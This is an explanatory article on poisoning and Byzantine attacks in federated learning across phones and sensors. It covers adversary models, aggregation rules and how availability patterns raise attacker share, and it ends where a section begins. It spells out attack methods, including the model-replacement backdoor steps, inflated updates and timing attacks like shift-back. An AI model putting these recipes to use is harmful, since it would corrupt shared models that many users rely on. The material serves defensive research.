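# Unverified and varied edge devices as a threat in collaborative learning, and how to model the attacker

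## What is collaborative learning on edge devices?

Collaborative learning, or federated learning, is a way to train one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each participating device downloads the current model, trains it briefly on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. A coordinator combines the changes from all the devices into a new version, and the cycle repeats. Edge devices are the machines at the outer end of a network that produce the data, such as phones, watches, cameras, cars and factory sensors.

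McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) coined the name "federated learning" and gave the method its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind. A keyboard app predicts the next word better if it has learned from what people type in chats, which is quite unlike the text on Wikipedia. But people also type passwords and private messages, and copying these to a data centre would put their privacy at risk, so federated learning keeps the text on the phone.

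Google put the idea into production in Gboard, its phone keyboard. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a Gboard model that predicts the next word and has about 1.4 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In five days, it trained on 600 million sentences stored on 1.5 million users' phones. Its top suggestion was right 16.4% of the time, compared with 13.0% for the older model.

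Researchers call each participating device a client and the coordinator the server. A client's update is what it sends back to the server. Strictly speaking, a client is anything that presents itself to the server as a device, whether or not a real device is behind it.

### One round of federated averaging

The algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging, looks for the parameters w that give the smallest average error over everybody's data:

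f(w) = Σₖ (nₖ / N) Fₖ(w)

Here Fₖ(w) is the model's average error on the data of client k, nₖ is the number of examples that client holds, and N is the total number of examples across all clients. Nobody holds all the data needed to calculate f(w) directly, so the server works towards a solution in rounds.

1. The server selects some of the clients that are available. In Google's system this was typically a few hundred phones, out of perhaps tens of thousands that had announced themselves. The clients whose updates the server ends up receiving form the round's active set.
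2. The server sends each selected client the current parameters, wₜ, and a training program.
3. Each client trains on its own data by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, works out which way to move each parameter to reduce the error on that batch, moves a small step that way, and goes on to the next batch. After one or more passes through its data it has its own version of the model, vₖ.
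4. The client returns its update, Δₖ = vₖ − wₜ.
5. The server averages the updates, weighting each by the client's number of examples, and adds the result to the model:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

The sum is over the active set, and n is the number of examples in that set. Then the next round begins. Gboard's next-word model took 3,000 rounds to train.

Suppose three phones hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and their updates to one parameter are +0.2, −0.1 and +0.1. The server weights each update by the phone's share of the examples, so it adds 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = +0.05 to the parameter. A phone with more examples has more influence on the result, and each phone reports its own number of examples.

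Averaging separately trained neural networks can work if they start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate small samples and then averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it made smaller errors on the full dataset than either original model. Federated averaging relies on the second case, since every client starts the round from the same wₜ. Letting clients do more training between reports also cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, which helps when a phone's upload link is the slow part.

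The weighted average in step 5 is an aggregation rule, the formula the server uses to combine updates. There are many others, including robust aggregation rules, which limit the effect of a minority of bad updates. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) reported in *Back to the Drawing Board* that deployed systems used only the plain average. The original algorithm also had no built-in defence, and McMahan and colleagues put clients that "never respond or send corrupted updates" outside the scope of their work.

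### Many phones or a few institutions

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of network. A cross-device network consists of thousands to 10 billion phones or other small devices. Only a small sample takes part in each round, the server has no lasting identifier for any device, and a given device will probably take part only once in the training of a model. Gboard is the standard example. A cross-silo network joins between 2 and 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks. They are nearly always online, the server can identify each one, and each can take part in every round.

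Cross-silo and cross-device learning differ as much in law as in engineering. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of cross-silo projects. Much of what they heard concerned privacy regulation, incentives and trust between the partners, and the remedies for distrust included legal contracts and a central coordinator. Unlike a phone, a hospital that sends in harmful updates has signed a contract and has an IT department to answer for them.

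Some projects fall in between. In *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to about a billion parameters across several university sites. The participants were institutions, but the researchers want a "click-to-join" system, and a coordinator is likely to know less about participants when joining is easier.

### Three properties of open device networks

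In a cross-device network, the participating devices change from round to round, and two consecutive rounds may have no device in common. Phones in Google's system took part only while idle, charging and on an unmetered connection, which happens mostly at night. In a mainly American population, the number of participating phones varied fourfold over the day. Between 6% and 10% of the selected phones dropped out before finishing, for instance because the network failed or the phone stopped meeting the conditions, so the server typically selected 130% of the target number.

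The devices also differ in hardware and data. Bonawitz and colleagues restricted their system to phones with recent versions of Android and at least 2 GB of memory, and the server ignored any phone that reported too late. Luo and colleagues have in mind a group of institutions where one site might offer a pair of older V100 data-centre chips, another a single RTX 4090 gaming card, and a third a bank of faster A100s. Sensors vary even more. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) lists cameras, accelerometers, medical wearables and vehicle radar, which all drift in different ways and produce updates of different quality.

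Data also differs between clients. One person may write thousands of messages in British English, while another writes a handful in American English. Researchers call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), meaning that no single client's data is a fair sample of the whole. Devices joining and leaving make this worse. British and American phones charge at different hours, so the mix of English among active devices changes with the time of day.

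Finally, the server cannot check the clients. It never receives the training data, so it cannot verify that anybody really typed those sentences. Google wanted participation to be anonymous, which ruled out tying a client to a user account. If a phone returns an odd update, its owner may be a nurse who types drug names all day, or somebody may be trying to steer the model. The server receives a list of numbers in both cases. Google's system could also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the sum of many updates, so it cannot inspect any single one.

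Remote attestation, a signed report from a device's hardware or operating system about what software it is running, provides a partial check. Google used Android's version to keep out non-genuine devices and apps. Bonawitz and colleagues credit it with "some protection" against compromised phones, but they leave open the case of a content farm, where people use genuine phones to feed a model whatever they like. Devices other than phones are often less secure to begin with. Dang and colleagues note that small connected devices may go without security patches and sit where an attacker can physically reach them.

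### Why designers accept these properties

Designers mostly accept these properties because they come with benefits. The data is valuable because it is varied and private, and letting the server inspect it would defeat much of the purpose of collaborative learning. Phones have to be free to leave, or training would drain their batteries and annoy their owners. Turning away weak or unknown devices would make the network smaller.

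In *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose training large language models on phones. They argue that high-quality public text is running out and that a few companies hold most of the computing power, while ordinary people's devices have plenty of untapped data and processing capacity. By their account, DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, was trained on 2,048 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of 59.3 teraflops (trillions of arithmetic operations per second) in 32-bit arithmetic, so the cluster's total is about 121,446 teraflops. A recent iPhone manages about 2 teraflops, so about 60,723 phones could match the cluster if they worked "ideally" in parallel.

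That ideal count assumes two teraflops per phone, which is a flagship phone's peak. Shen and colleagues put the average for phones made in 2024 at 1.38 teraflops, which would raise the count to about 88,000. All of these phones would have to work at once. Google's 2019 system had about 10 million devices active daily, but at most about 10,000 took part at any moment, though it had little use for more. Communication is harder still. McMahan and colleagues assumed an upload speed of 1 megabyte per second or less. At 1 megabyte per second, an uncompressed update to a model of 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take about 55 hours to send.

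Shen and colleagues concede much of this. Phone chips are built for running models rather than training them, and a phone might handle a model of 100 million parameters when the target has 100 billion. They call the training of large language models on small devices an open problem. The figure of 60,723 is therefore best read as a comparison of raw computing power. It still suggests that such a project would need tens of thousands of strangers' devices, admitted with little vetting. Some networks already let strangers help train language models, usually on far stronger hardware than a phone.

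Google, meanwhile, has moved some training from phones to servers. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system for Gboard in which phones encrypt their training data and upload it. Training then runs on servers inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can prove to outsiders what program they are running. The paper's reasons for the move include phones' unpredictable availability and uneven hardware, and the limit that on-device training puts on model size.

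### The parts of an adversary model

Calling a network secure means little without specifying which attackers it is secure against. An adversary model is a stated set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Shejwalkar and colleagues divide it into objective, knowledge and capability, and most of the literature uses some version of that division.

Attackers' aims fall roughly into two groups. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model worse at everything. In a targeted attack, often called a backdoor, the attacker changes the model's behaviour on only a few chosen inputs, so the model still does well on ordinary accuracy tests. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds and otherwise works normally. They also point out that the two aims can overlap. An attack might make the model worse for everyone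 except one small group of users.

In a threat model, the attacker's knowledge means what they know about the model, the aggregation rule and the honest clients' data. Federated learning reveals more to an attacker than most systems do, because the server sends the current model to every client it selects. An attacker who controls the software on one selected client can read that copy, though it goes out of date as soon as the round ends.

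An attacker's capability covers how many clients it controls, how often they take part, whether they act together, and whether the attacker can change tactics during training. The attacker share is the fraction of clients the attacker controls, and its definition must specify whether that is a fraction of all registered clients or of those active in a round. If an attacker holds 1% of all registered clients and the server draws 300 at random for each round, a round will include three of the attacker's clients on average, but about one round in twenty will include none. The most pessimistic assumption about behaviour is the Byzantine client, a term from distributed computing for a participant that may send anything, through malice or a fault.

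An attacker's capability also includes what they can alter on a device. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data while the client's software runs as intended. A simple version is label flipping. The attacker might relabel every handwritten 0 as a 9 and every 1 as an 8, and the software would then correctly compute an update from the mislabeled examples. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the software and writes the update directly.

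Model poisoning is at least as powerful as data poisoning, because corrupted data can do harm only through the update it produces. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No false data can produce a gradient of 50, but an attacker who writes the update can enter 50 directly. Data poisoning, however, does not require breaking into the device's software, so an attacker may manage it on many more devices. Which attacks are possible also depends on the system's design. In Google's new arrangement for Gboard, an attacker can still upload false data from a phone, but cannot falsify the phone's update because the servers compute it.

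An attacker's clients can be compromised or fake. A compromised client is a real user's device that the attacker has taken over, for example with malware. A fake client is an identity the attacker has created with no genuine user behind it, and posing as many such clients is a Sybil attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues, however, call any client that an attacker owns or controls "compromised". *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) presents its attack as the first model-poisoning attack to rely on fake clients. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker could take over a large fraction of the genuine clients, which Cao and Gong thought unrealistic in a network of millions.

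In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) point out that free emulators let an attacker run many fake Android phones on one computer and fully control each one, whereas compromising real phones requires getting past their security software. But a real phone holds a real person's data, which helps the attacker compute updates that resemble honest ones. Mozaffari and colleagues also describe a mixed approach, in which the attacker compromises a few real devices, trains a generative model on their data, and uses its output to give a larger number of fake clients plausible examples.

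## How does one malicious device change the shared model?

Under plain averaging, an attacker who controls one client in the round can move the shared model any distance in any direction. Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data each send an update for one parameter. Nine honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. The malicious tenth client sends −19. The ten updates add up to −10, so their average is −1, and the parameter moves by the same amount as it would have without the attacker but in the opposite direction.

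The attacker can calculate what to send for any result. If there are n clients and the attacker wants the average to be U, the malicious client sends

m = nU − (sum of the honest updates)

In the example, this is 10 × (−1) − 9 = −19. To make the average 50, the client would send 491. More generally, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines updates by any weighted sum that gives every client some weight, one client can force the result to any value, for all of the model's parameters at once. Adding honest clients doesn't help, because the attacker can send a bigger number.

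An attacker rarely knows the sum of the honest updates, but a guess may be good enough. Honest updates are small once the model has nearly finished learning, so the attacker can ignore them and multiply the desired change by the number of clients. The attacker can also overstate how much data the malicious client has. If the nine honest clients report 100 examples each and the malicious one reports 900, the malicious client gets half the total weight, and an update of −3 is enough to bring the average to −1.

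Blanchard and colleagues' proof assumes that the malicious client takes part in the round and knows what the other clients sent. Shejwalkar and colleagues dispute the common conclusion that one such client ruins training in practice. In their experiments, plain averaging still produced usable models when the attacker controlled a realistic share of the clients in a large network.

### Four rules that limit a bad update

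The median is the middle value when the numbers are in order, or the average of the two middle values if the count is even. In the example, both middle values are 1.0, so the median is 1.0. The median would still be 1.0 if the malicious client sent −19 billion. For a real model, the server takes the median of each parameter separately.

The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of values at each end and averages the rest. Without −19 and 1.2, the remaining eight values average 0.975, which is slightly low because the 1.2 came from an honest client. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed both the median and the trimmed mean, and proved that under certain conditions their errors shrink about as fast as any method's can as the amount of data grows. But the server must decide in advance how many values to trim. If a second malicious client joins and also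 sends −19, and the server still trims one value at each end, the result is about −1.24.

Norm bounding limits the size of each update. An update's norm is its length, the square root of the sum of the squares of its entries. If the norm is over the limit, the server scales the whole update down to the limit, keeping its direction. With a limit of 2, an update of (3, 4), which has norm 5, becomes (1.2, 1.6). In the ten-client example, −19 becomes −2, and the average is 0.7. The malicious client still pulls the model in the wrong direction, but the limit caps the size of its contribution.

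The limit on an update's norm has to be close to the norm of honest updates. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues trained a digit recogniser on the handwriting of 3,383 people. Each round had 30 clients, one of them malicious, and the attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but a limit of 5 was too loose. *RoFL* (2021) recommends adjusting the limit to the current size of honest updates, but that size is hard to estimate when some of the clients the server measures are malicious.

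Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks one client's whole update and discards the others. The server chooses a number f, the most malicious clients it wants to withstand. It scores each of the n updates by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then keeps the update with the lowest score. In the example, with f = 1, each score uses the seven nearest neighbours. An update of 1.0 scores 0.08 and the update of −19 scores about 2,788, so Krum returns 1.0.

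Krum counts only an update's near neighbours, which prevents an attack that two malicious clients could otherwise carry out together. Suppose the server instead picked the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, including distant ones. If one malicious client sent −109 and its partner sent −10, the average of all eleven updates would be −10. The average always has the smallest total squared distance to a set of points, so the server would pick the partner's −10. Under Krum, the partner's nearest neighbours are honest updates about 11 away, so the server does not pick its update.

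Krum's guarantee requires n, the number of clients, to be at least 2f + 3, where f is the number of malicious clients. Up to f of an update's n − f − 2 nearest neighbours could be malicious, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest, and that number must be at least one. With ten clients, Krum can therefore withstand three malicious ones, but it needs eleven to withstand four. The guarantee also requires honest updates to vary little compared with the size of the true gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the model's error.

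Robust rules can also reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 1,000 clients holding different kinds of data.

| Aggregation rule | Result in the ten-client example | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1 | 86.6% |
| Median | 1.0 | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.975 | 86.6% |
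| Norm bounding, limit 2 | 0.7 | 86.6% |
| Krum | 1.0 | 46.9% |

Krum does so badly at least partly because it uses only one client's update per round. Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several of the best-scoring updates, reached 86.2%.

### What false data cannot do

The limit on false data in the max(x, y) example also applies to real models. In logistic regression, a simple model that outputs a probability p, the gradient for one example with respect to one weight is (p − y)x, where y is the label, 0 or 1, and x is the input. If x is a pixel's brightness from 0 to 1, the gradient lies between −1 and 1, whatever picture and label the attacker invents. With a step size of 1, false data can move the weight by at most 1 per training step, so it cannot produce an update of −19 in a single step.

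Neural networks are more complicated, but an attacker who can only change the training data is limited there too. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, point out that a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the parameters of a typical network. Changing the image can therefore produce only some of the possible gradients.

An attacker can need far fewer clients with model poisoning than with data poisoning. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, introduced model poisoning and tested it on a word predictor with 80,000 participants. The attacker wanted the model to complete certain sentences with a chosen word. To succeed half the time, the attacker needed 8 compromised clients with model poisoning and 400 with data poisoning.

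*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) proves that Byzantine clients can make training more unstable than data poisoning can, even when both attacks are as harmful as possible. Instability here means how much the trained model can change when one honest example changes, which affects how well the model handles new data. With f malicious clients out of n, data poisoning adds instability in proportion to f/(n − f), while Byzantine clients can add at least √(f/(n − 2f)), ignoring constant factors. For 7 malicious clients out of 15, these come to about 0.9 and 2.6. A poisoned client has to fix its dataset before training starts, and its updates remain gradients of the model's real error function, whereas a Byzantine client can watch the other updates and change tactics at any moment. The proof assumes one particular robust rule, a simple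 (convex) error function and an attacker share of at least a third. For smaller shares, the only evidence is from simulations, which also show a gap.

Even so, data poisoning can be severe. Bouaziz and colleagues searched for images whose gradients closely matched a malicious gradient. Poisoning as little as 1% of the data could reduce a neural network to guessing. Their attacker knew the model's current parameters and made new images at every training step, which most data poisoning attackers are not assumed to do. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that false data can match any malicious stream of gradients that converges. The proof assumes convex error functions and a system that also learns a personal model for each user.

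The case for a robust aggregation rule is weaker when the data poisoning is cruder. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) considers attackers who can only change labels. When clients' data differ enough, the plain average is close to the best possible rule, and robust rules sometimes do worse.

### Three kinds of damage

The simplest effect is a general loss of accuracy. The attacker might send the honest update with its sign reversed, add random noise, or train the model to make its error larger. Sun and colleagues consider such attacks easier to detect because the model visibly gets worse. Shejwalkar and colleagues worry more about them because a loss of accuracy can affect many users and may go unnoticed for a long time. Both can be right, since a collapse in accuracy is obvious but a drop of a point or two could have many causes.

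An attacker can also cause errors on chosen inputs, such as ten particular photographs or, in Sun and colleagues' experiment, handwritten 7s from certain writers. The server would have to test the model on those inputs to find the errors.

The third effect is a hidden trigger, or a backdoor in the narrower sense, which makes the model respond wrongly whenever an input has a certain feature. The feature may occur naturally, like a racing stripe on a car, or the attacker may add it, like a sticker on a stop sign. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. With a backdoor in the shared model, every car that uses the model will make the mistake, and the attacker doesn't have to alter hundreds of billboards, as fooling an unmodified model could require.

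One client can plant a backdoor in a single round by a method called model replacement:

1. The attacker takes the current model and trains it on a mixture of normal data and backdoor examples, such as striped cars labelled as birds.
2. They subtract the current model from the result to get the change they want.
3. They multiply this change by the factor that averaging will divide it by. If 100 clients have equal weight, the factor is 100.
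4. The server averages the updates. Honest updates are small late in training, so the new shared model is nearly the attacker's model.

In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, one attacker needed only one round to make the shared model respond to the backdoor 100% of the time. The model can keep its ordinary accuracy because the attacker also trains on normal data.

Norm bounding works well against this attack because multiplying by 100 produces a very large update. A patient attacker can instead spread the change over smaller updates. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) describes a backdoor attack that succeeds under a tight norm limit, even when the attacker has few chances to take part in training. Krum and the median stopped this backdoor attack, but it was designed specifically to beat norm bounding.

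### When a broken device looks like an attacker

A server that receives −19 cannot tell from the number alone whether it came from an attack or a hardware fault. Computers store a number's sign, exponent and digits in separate bits, and a fault can flip any of them. Flipping the sign bit turns 1.0 into −1.0, which is exactly what a sign-reversing attacker would send. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.8 in ordinary 32-bit format into about 2.7 × 10³⁸.

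Most of the evidence on such faults in training comes from data centres. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately flipped bits while training small language models on a data-centre chip. Some faults raised the gradient's norm from its usual value of about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, or to infinity, though many had little effect on the model's accuracy. The experiment is a stress test, because they injected faults much more often than faults occur in real systems.

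Real faults seem to be milder. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that the errors from real hardware defects were small compared with the gradient in any one training step. But *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that small errors can do damage because some bias later updates, while some large errors fade. None of these studies tested how often phones and sensors produce such faults.

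Bad data is probably a more common problem on edge devices than malice. Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, distinguish malicious clients from "unreliable" ones, which are honest but have some poor data, such as blurred pictures from a cheap camera. Unreliable clients' updates looked much like those of attackers who add random noise. Gupta and colleagues separated the two by comparing each client's updates over many rounds, because deliberate noise usually puts an update further from those of other clients, though they concede that there is no clear-cut line. Their method needs the server to recognise the same client from round to round, which it can't do in a phone network like Google's. It also assumes that malicious clients attack every time.

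An aggregation rule can work without identifying whether a bad update comes from a fault or an attack. Yin and colleagues use the Byzantine client to represent both crashes and attacks, so a rule that withstands the worst updates a client could send also withstands those from a broken device. The cause does matter when deciding what to do about the client. A cheap camera may be the only one that photographs a rare kind of object, and banning it would remove those pictures from training. The cause also matters for the adversary model, because a broken device's errors are not designed to evade the aggregation rule or coordinated with those of other devices.

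### What robust rules presuppose

The guarantees behind the median, the trimmed mean and Krum require a majority of the active clients to be honest. If ten clients send 1.0 and ten send −19, nothing in the numbers shows which group is honest, and a rule that gets the right answer would get the wrong one if the groups swapped values. No method can therefore guarantee a useful model when attackers make up half or more of the clients, a threshold called the breakdown point. This limit applies to each round separately. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, note that malicious clients can control the result of any round in which there are more of them than the rule allows for. As devices join and leave, this can happen even if most registered clients are honest.

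Norm bounding can fail even when most clients are honest. If each update's norm is limited to 2, four malicious clients sending −2 outweigh six honest clients sending 1.0, and the average is −0.2.

Honest updates also have to resemble one another. Allouah and colleagues define a robust rule by how far its result can be from the honest average:

(distance from the honest average)² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of honest updates from their own average)

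The number κ (kappa) depends on the rule and on how many malicious clients it must withstand. If all honest clients send the same update, the right-hand side is zero and the rule must return exactly that update. The more the honest updates differ from one another, the further an attacker can move the result. The nine honest updates in the example all lie within 0.2 of their average, so −19 stands out. If the devices' data differed so much that honest updates ranged from −20 to 20, −19 would not stand out.

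## Why does it matter that devices join and leave?

A robust aggregation rule's guarantee depends on the attacker's share of the devices active in each round, and that share changes as devices join and leave. If 10% of registered clients are malicious, a round of ten clients will include one malicious client on average, but many rounds will include none and a few will include five or more.

### How often does an attacker hold half of a round?

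Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, work out how common such rounds are. Let q be the attacker's share of all registered clients, and suppose k clients take part, with every registered client equally likely to be among them. In a large population, the chance that exactly i of the k are malicious is

C(k, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ᵏ⁻ⁱ

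where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i clients out of k. With q = 0.1 and k = 10, the chance of exactly five malicious clients is 252 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵, or 0.149%. Adding the chances of six to ten brings the total to about 0.16%, or one round in about 600.

Training takes many rounds, though. If P is the chance for one round and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one such round in W rounds is 1 − (1 − P)ᵂ. Over 1,000 rounds it comes to about 80%. The same formulas give the chance for other round sizes:

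| Clients per round | Malicious half in at least one of 1,000 rounds, 10% share | The same, 20% share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 93% |
| 30 | 0.004% | 21% |
| 50 | under 0.0001% | 0.2% |

The risk falls quickly as rounds grow, because the attacker's share varies less in a larger sample. Its standard deviation is about √(q(1 − q)/k), which for a 10% share is 9.5 percentage points with 10 clients and 1.7 points with 300. Google's phone system used a few hundred clients per round, so chance alone posed little risk. Even an attacker with 40% of all clients would have only about a one-in-four chance of holding half of the clients in at least one of 1,000 rounds of 300 clients. Networks with small rounds are more exposed. Maric and Abbas consider devices that connect through satellites and aircraft, which may be in range only briefly.

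Many aggregation rules fail before half the clients in a round are malicious. Krum can withstand three malicious clients out of ten, but if 10% of all clients are malicious, four or more appear in 1.3% of rounds. A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end can handle the average round, which has one malicious client, but it cannot remove them all in the 26% of rounds that have more. Defenses therefore need to handle more malicious clients than the average round contains.

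Shrinking a round can lower or raise the risk. If an attacker controls 10% of clients, its chance of holding half or more of a round falls from 5.2% to 2.8% when the round shrinks from four clients to three, then rises to 19% with two. The jump occurs because one malicious client is half of a two-client round but a third of a three-client round.

### How many clients does a round need?

Allouah and colleagues approach the problem from the other side and ask how large a round must be to keep the attacker below a chosen limit. Let n be the number of clients per round and b the most malicious clients the aggregation rule can withstand. With probability at least p, none of T rounds will exceed the limit if

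n ≥ ln(T / (1 − p)) / D(b/n, q)

where D(a, q) = a ln(a/q) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − q)), and b/n lies between q and one half. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is large when a sample with a malicious share of a would be a very unlikely draw from a population with a share of q.

Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, the attacker's share is 10%, and the server wants 99% confidence. The logarithm is ln(100,000), about 11.51. With 25 clients and a limit of 12, b/n is 0.48, and

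D(0.48, 0.1) = 0.48 ln(4.8) + 0.52 ln(0.578) ≈ 0.468

Dividing 11.51 by 0.468 gives 24.6, so 25 clients are enough. This condition is conservative, since by the exact formula the chance of 13 or more malicious clients in at least one of the 1,000 rounds is about 0.016%, well below the 1% allowed.

The required size grows slowly with the length of training and steeply with the attacker's share. Allouah and colleagues also give a simpler formula for a size above which a workable limit always exists. With a 10% share, the formula gives 28 clients for 1,000 rounds and 41 for a million rounds. For 1,000 rounds, it gives 60 clients with a 20% share and 634 with a 40% share.

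A server may want more clients per round than the minimum. If it allows for 12 malicious clients out of 25, it uses a rule that tolerates a 48% share when the true share is 10%, and the error that malicious clients can cause grows with the tolerated share. With larger rounds, the server can use a rule that tolerates a smaller share. In this example, the theoretical guarantee improves by at most a constant factor beyond 389 clients.

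Allouah and colleagues tested the idea by training a model to recognise handwritten characters over 500 rounds, with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious. Training failed when fewer than 30 clients took part per round. The simpler formula would have required 57, which again suggests that the theory overestimates how many are needed. Both the theory and the experiment assume that the server draws clients uniformly at random from everyone registered, but in a network of phones it can only draw from those online.

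### When attackers are online more than honest users

Most phones are available for training only occasionally. *Resource-Efficient Federated Learning* (2021) analysed a week of activity by 136,000 phone users and found that up to 70% were available for less than ten minutes at a time. *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2026) uses records of 1,000 devices, of which 213 were available less than 5% of the time and over 60% were available less than half the time. *Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn* (2026) uses a third set of records, in which only about 10–22% of clients are available, in bursts.

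An attacker's devices need not follow this pattern. An emulated phone can report all day that it is idle, charging and on Wi-Fi. If malicious clients are available a fraction aₘ of the time and honest ones a fraction aₕ, Maric and Abbas give the attacker's expected share of those available as

q aₘ / (q aₘ + (1 − q) aₕ)

Suppose 1% of registered devices are malicious and always online, while honest devices are online a tenth of the time. The attacker's share of online devices is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099), or about 9.2%. With ten clients per round, the chance that at least half are malicious in at least one of 1,000 rounds rises from about 1 in 40,000 at a 1% share to 67% at a 9.2% share.

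Larger rounds don't solve this problem, because they bring the attacker's share of a round closer to its share of the available devices, which may be far above its share of the registered ones. If honest devices are online a tenth of the time and the attacker's are always online, an attacker with one registered device in eleven holds half of those available, however many the server picks. These figures rest on an assumption about when the attacker's devices are online, since the phone records describe ordinary users.

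Client selection can favour the attacker further. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) notes that a dishonest client may exaggerate its capabilities to be selected for a round. Replying quickly can also help an attacker if the server selects more clients than it needs, as Google's did. If the server selects 130 clients and keeps the first 100 replies, 13 malicious clients that all reply in time make up 10% of the selected clients but 13% of the active set.

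The best times to attack are also fairly predictable, because phone availability follows a daily cycle. Kairouz and colleagues note in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that the cycle varies with geography and demographics. If an attacker keeps 100 devices online while the number of honest ones falls from 2,000 at night to 500 by day, the attacker's share rises from 4.8% to 16.7%. The server may still fill every round with the usual number of clients, so counting participants wouldn't reveal the change.

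### Attackers who wait or change devices

So far the malicious clients have attacked whenever they took part. Maric and Abbas point out that these clients could instead stay away while honest clients dominate, then join together when few others are online. They could also take part throughout but behave honestly until enough of them are present for the attack to succeed.

Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) built an attack of the second sort, called shift-back, in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*. The malicious clients follow the training instructions except in rounds where they form a majority. In those rounds, each sends the difference between the model's original parameters and its current ones, which pushes the model back to where training began. In one test, 5 of the 20 clients were malicious and the server drew 4 clients per round. In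 about one round in 31, at least three of those four would be malicious. That was enough to keep a simple classifier stuck at its starting point, even though every client had the same data and the server used a robust rule.

An attacker can also vary which devices misbehave. This matters because the strongest defences need some memory of past rounds. A rule that uses only the current round's updates can miss a small malicious bias within the normal variation of honest updates, and an attacker can repeat it every round. The usual remedy is momentum, in which each device sends a running average of its gradients instead of only the latest one. Averaging reduces random variation, so a persistent bias stands out. But a device that misbehaved 50 rounds ago and is now honest may still be sending an average that contains its old false gradients.

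*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) tested this weakness on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Eight of the 17 devices were malicious at any time, and the experiment periodically chose a new eight at random. Momentum that averaged over about 100 rounds failed when the malicious group changed every 100 rounds, while momentum over about 10 rounds still worked when the group changed every 20. Averaging over more rounds protects better against a fixed set of attackers but worse against a changing one.

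Dorfman and colleagues' own method does most of its averaging within a round, by occasionally asking devices for gradients based on many more examples. In theory, it can handle changes in about √T of T rounds, or around 100 in 10,000 ignoring constants, without training much more slowly. The proof assumes that all devices draw on the same data, which phones don't. The threat is also rather hard for a human attacker to carry out. If a new random group misbehaves every 20 rounds, nearly every device will be malicious at some point, so the attacker needs access to nearly all of them. Devices with intermittent faults fit the pattern better.

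A simpler attack is to return under a new identity. If the server bans a client or lowers its reputation, the attacker can register a new one. In a network like Google's, where the server has no lasting identifier for a phone, the attacker may not need to. *FLINT* (2023) describes a platform that lets developers restrict training by account reputation, account age and time of last participation. A minimum account age would force an attacker to prepare identities in advance, but it would also exclude new users. How often an attacker can start again depends on how difficult or expensive it is to get a new identity and how well the server can check it.

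### Why client histories are often too short

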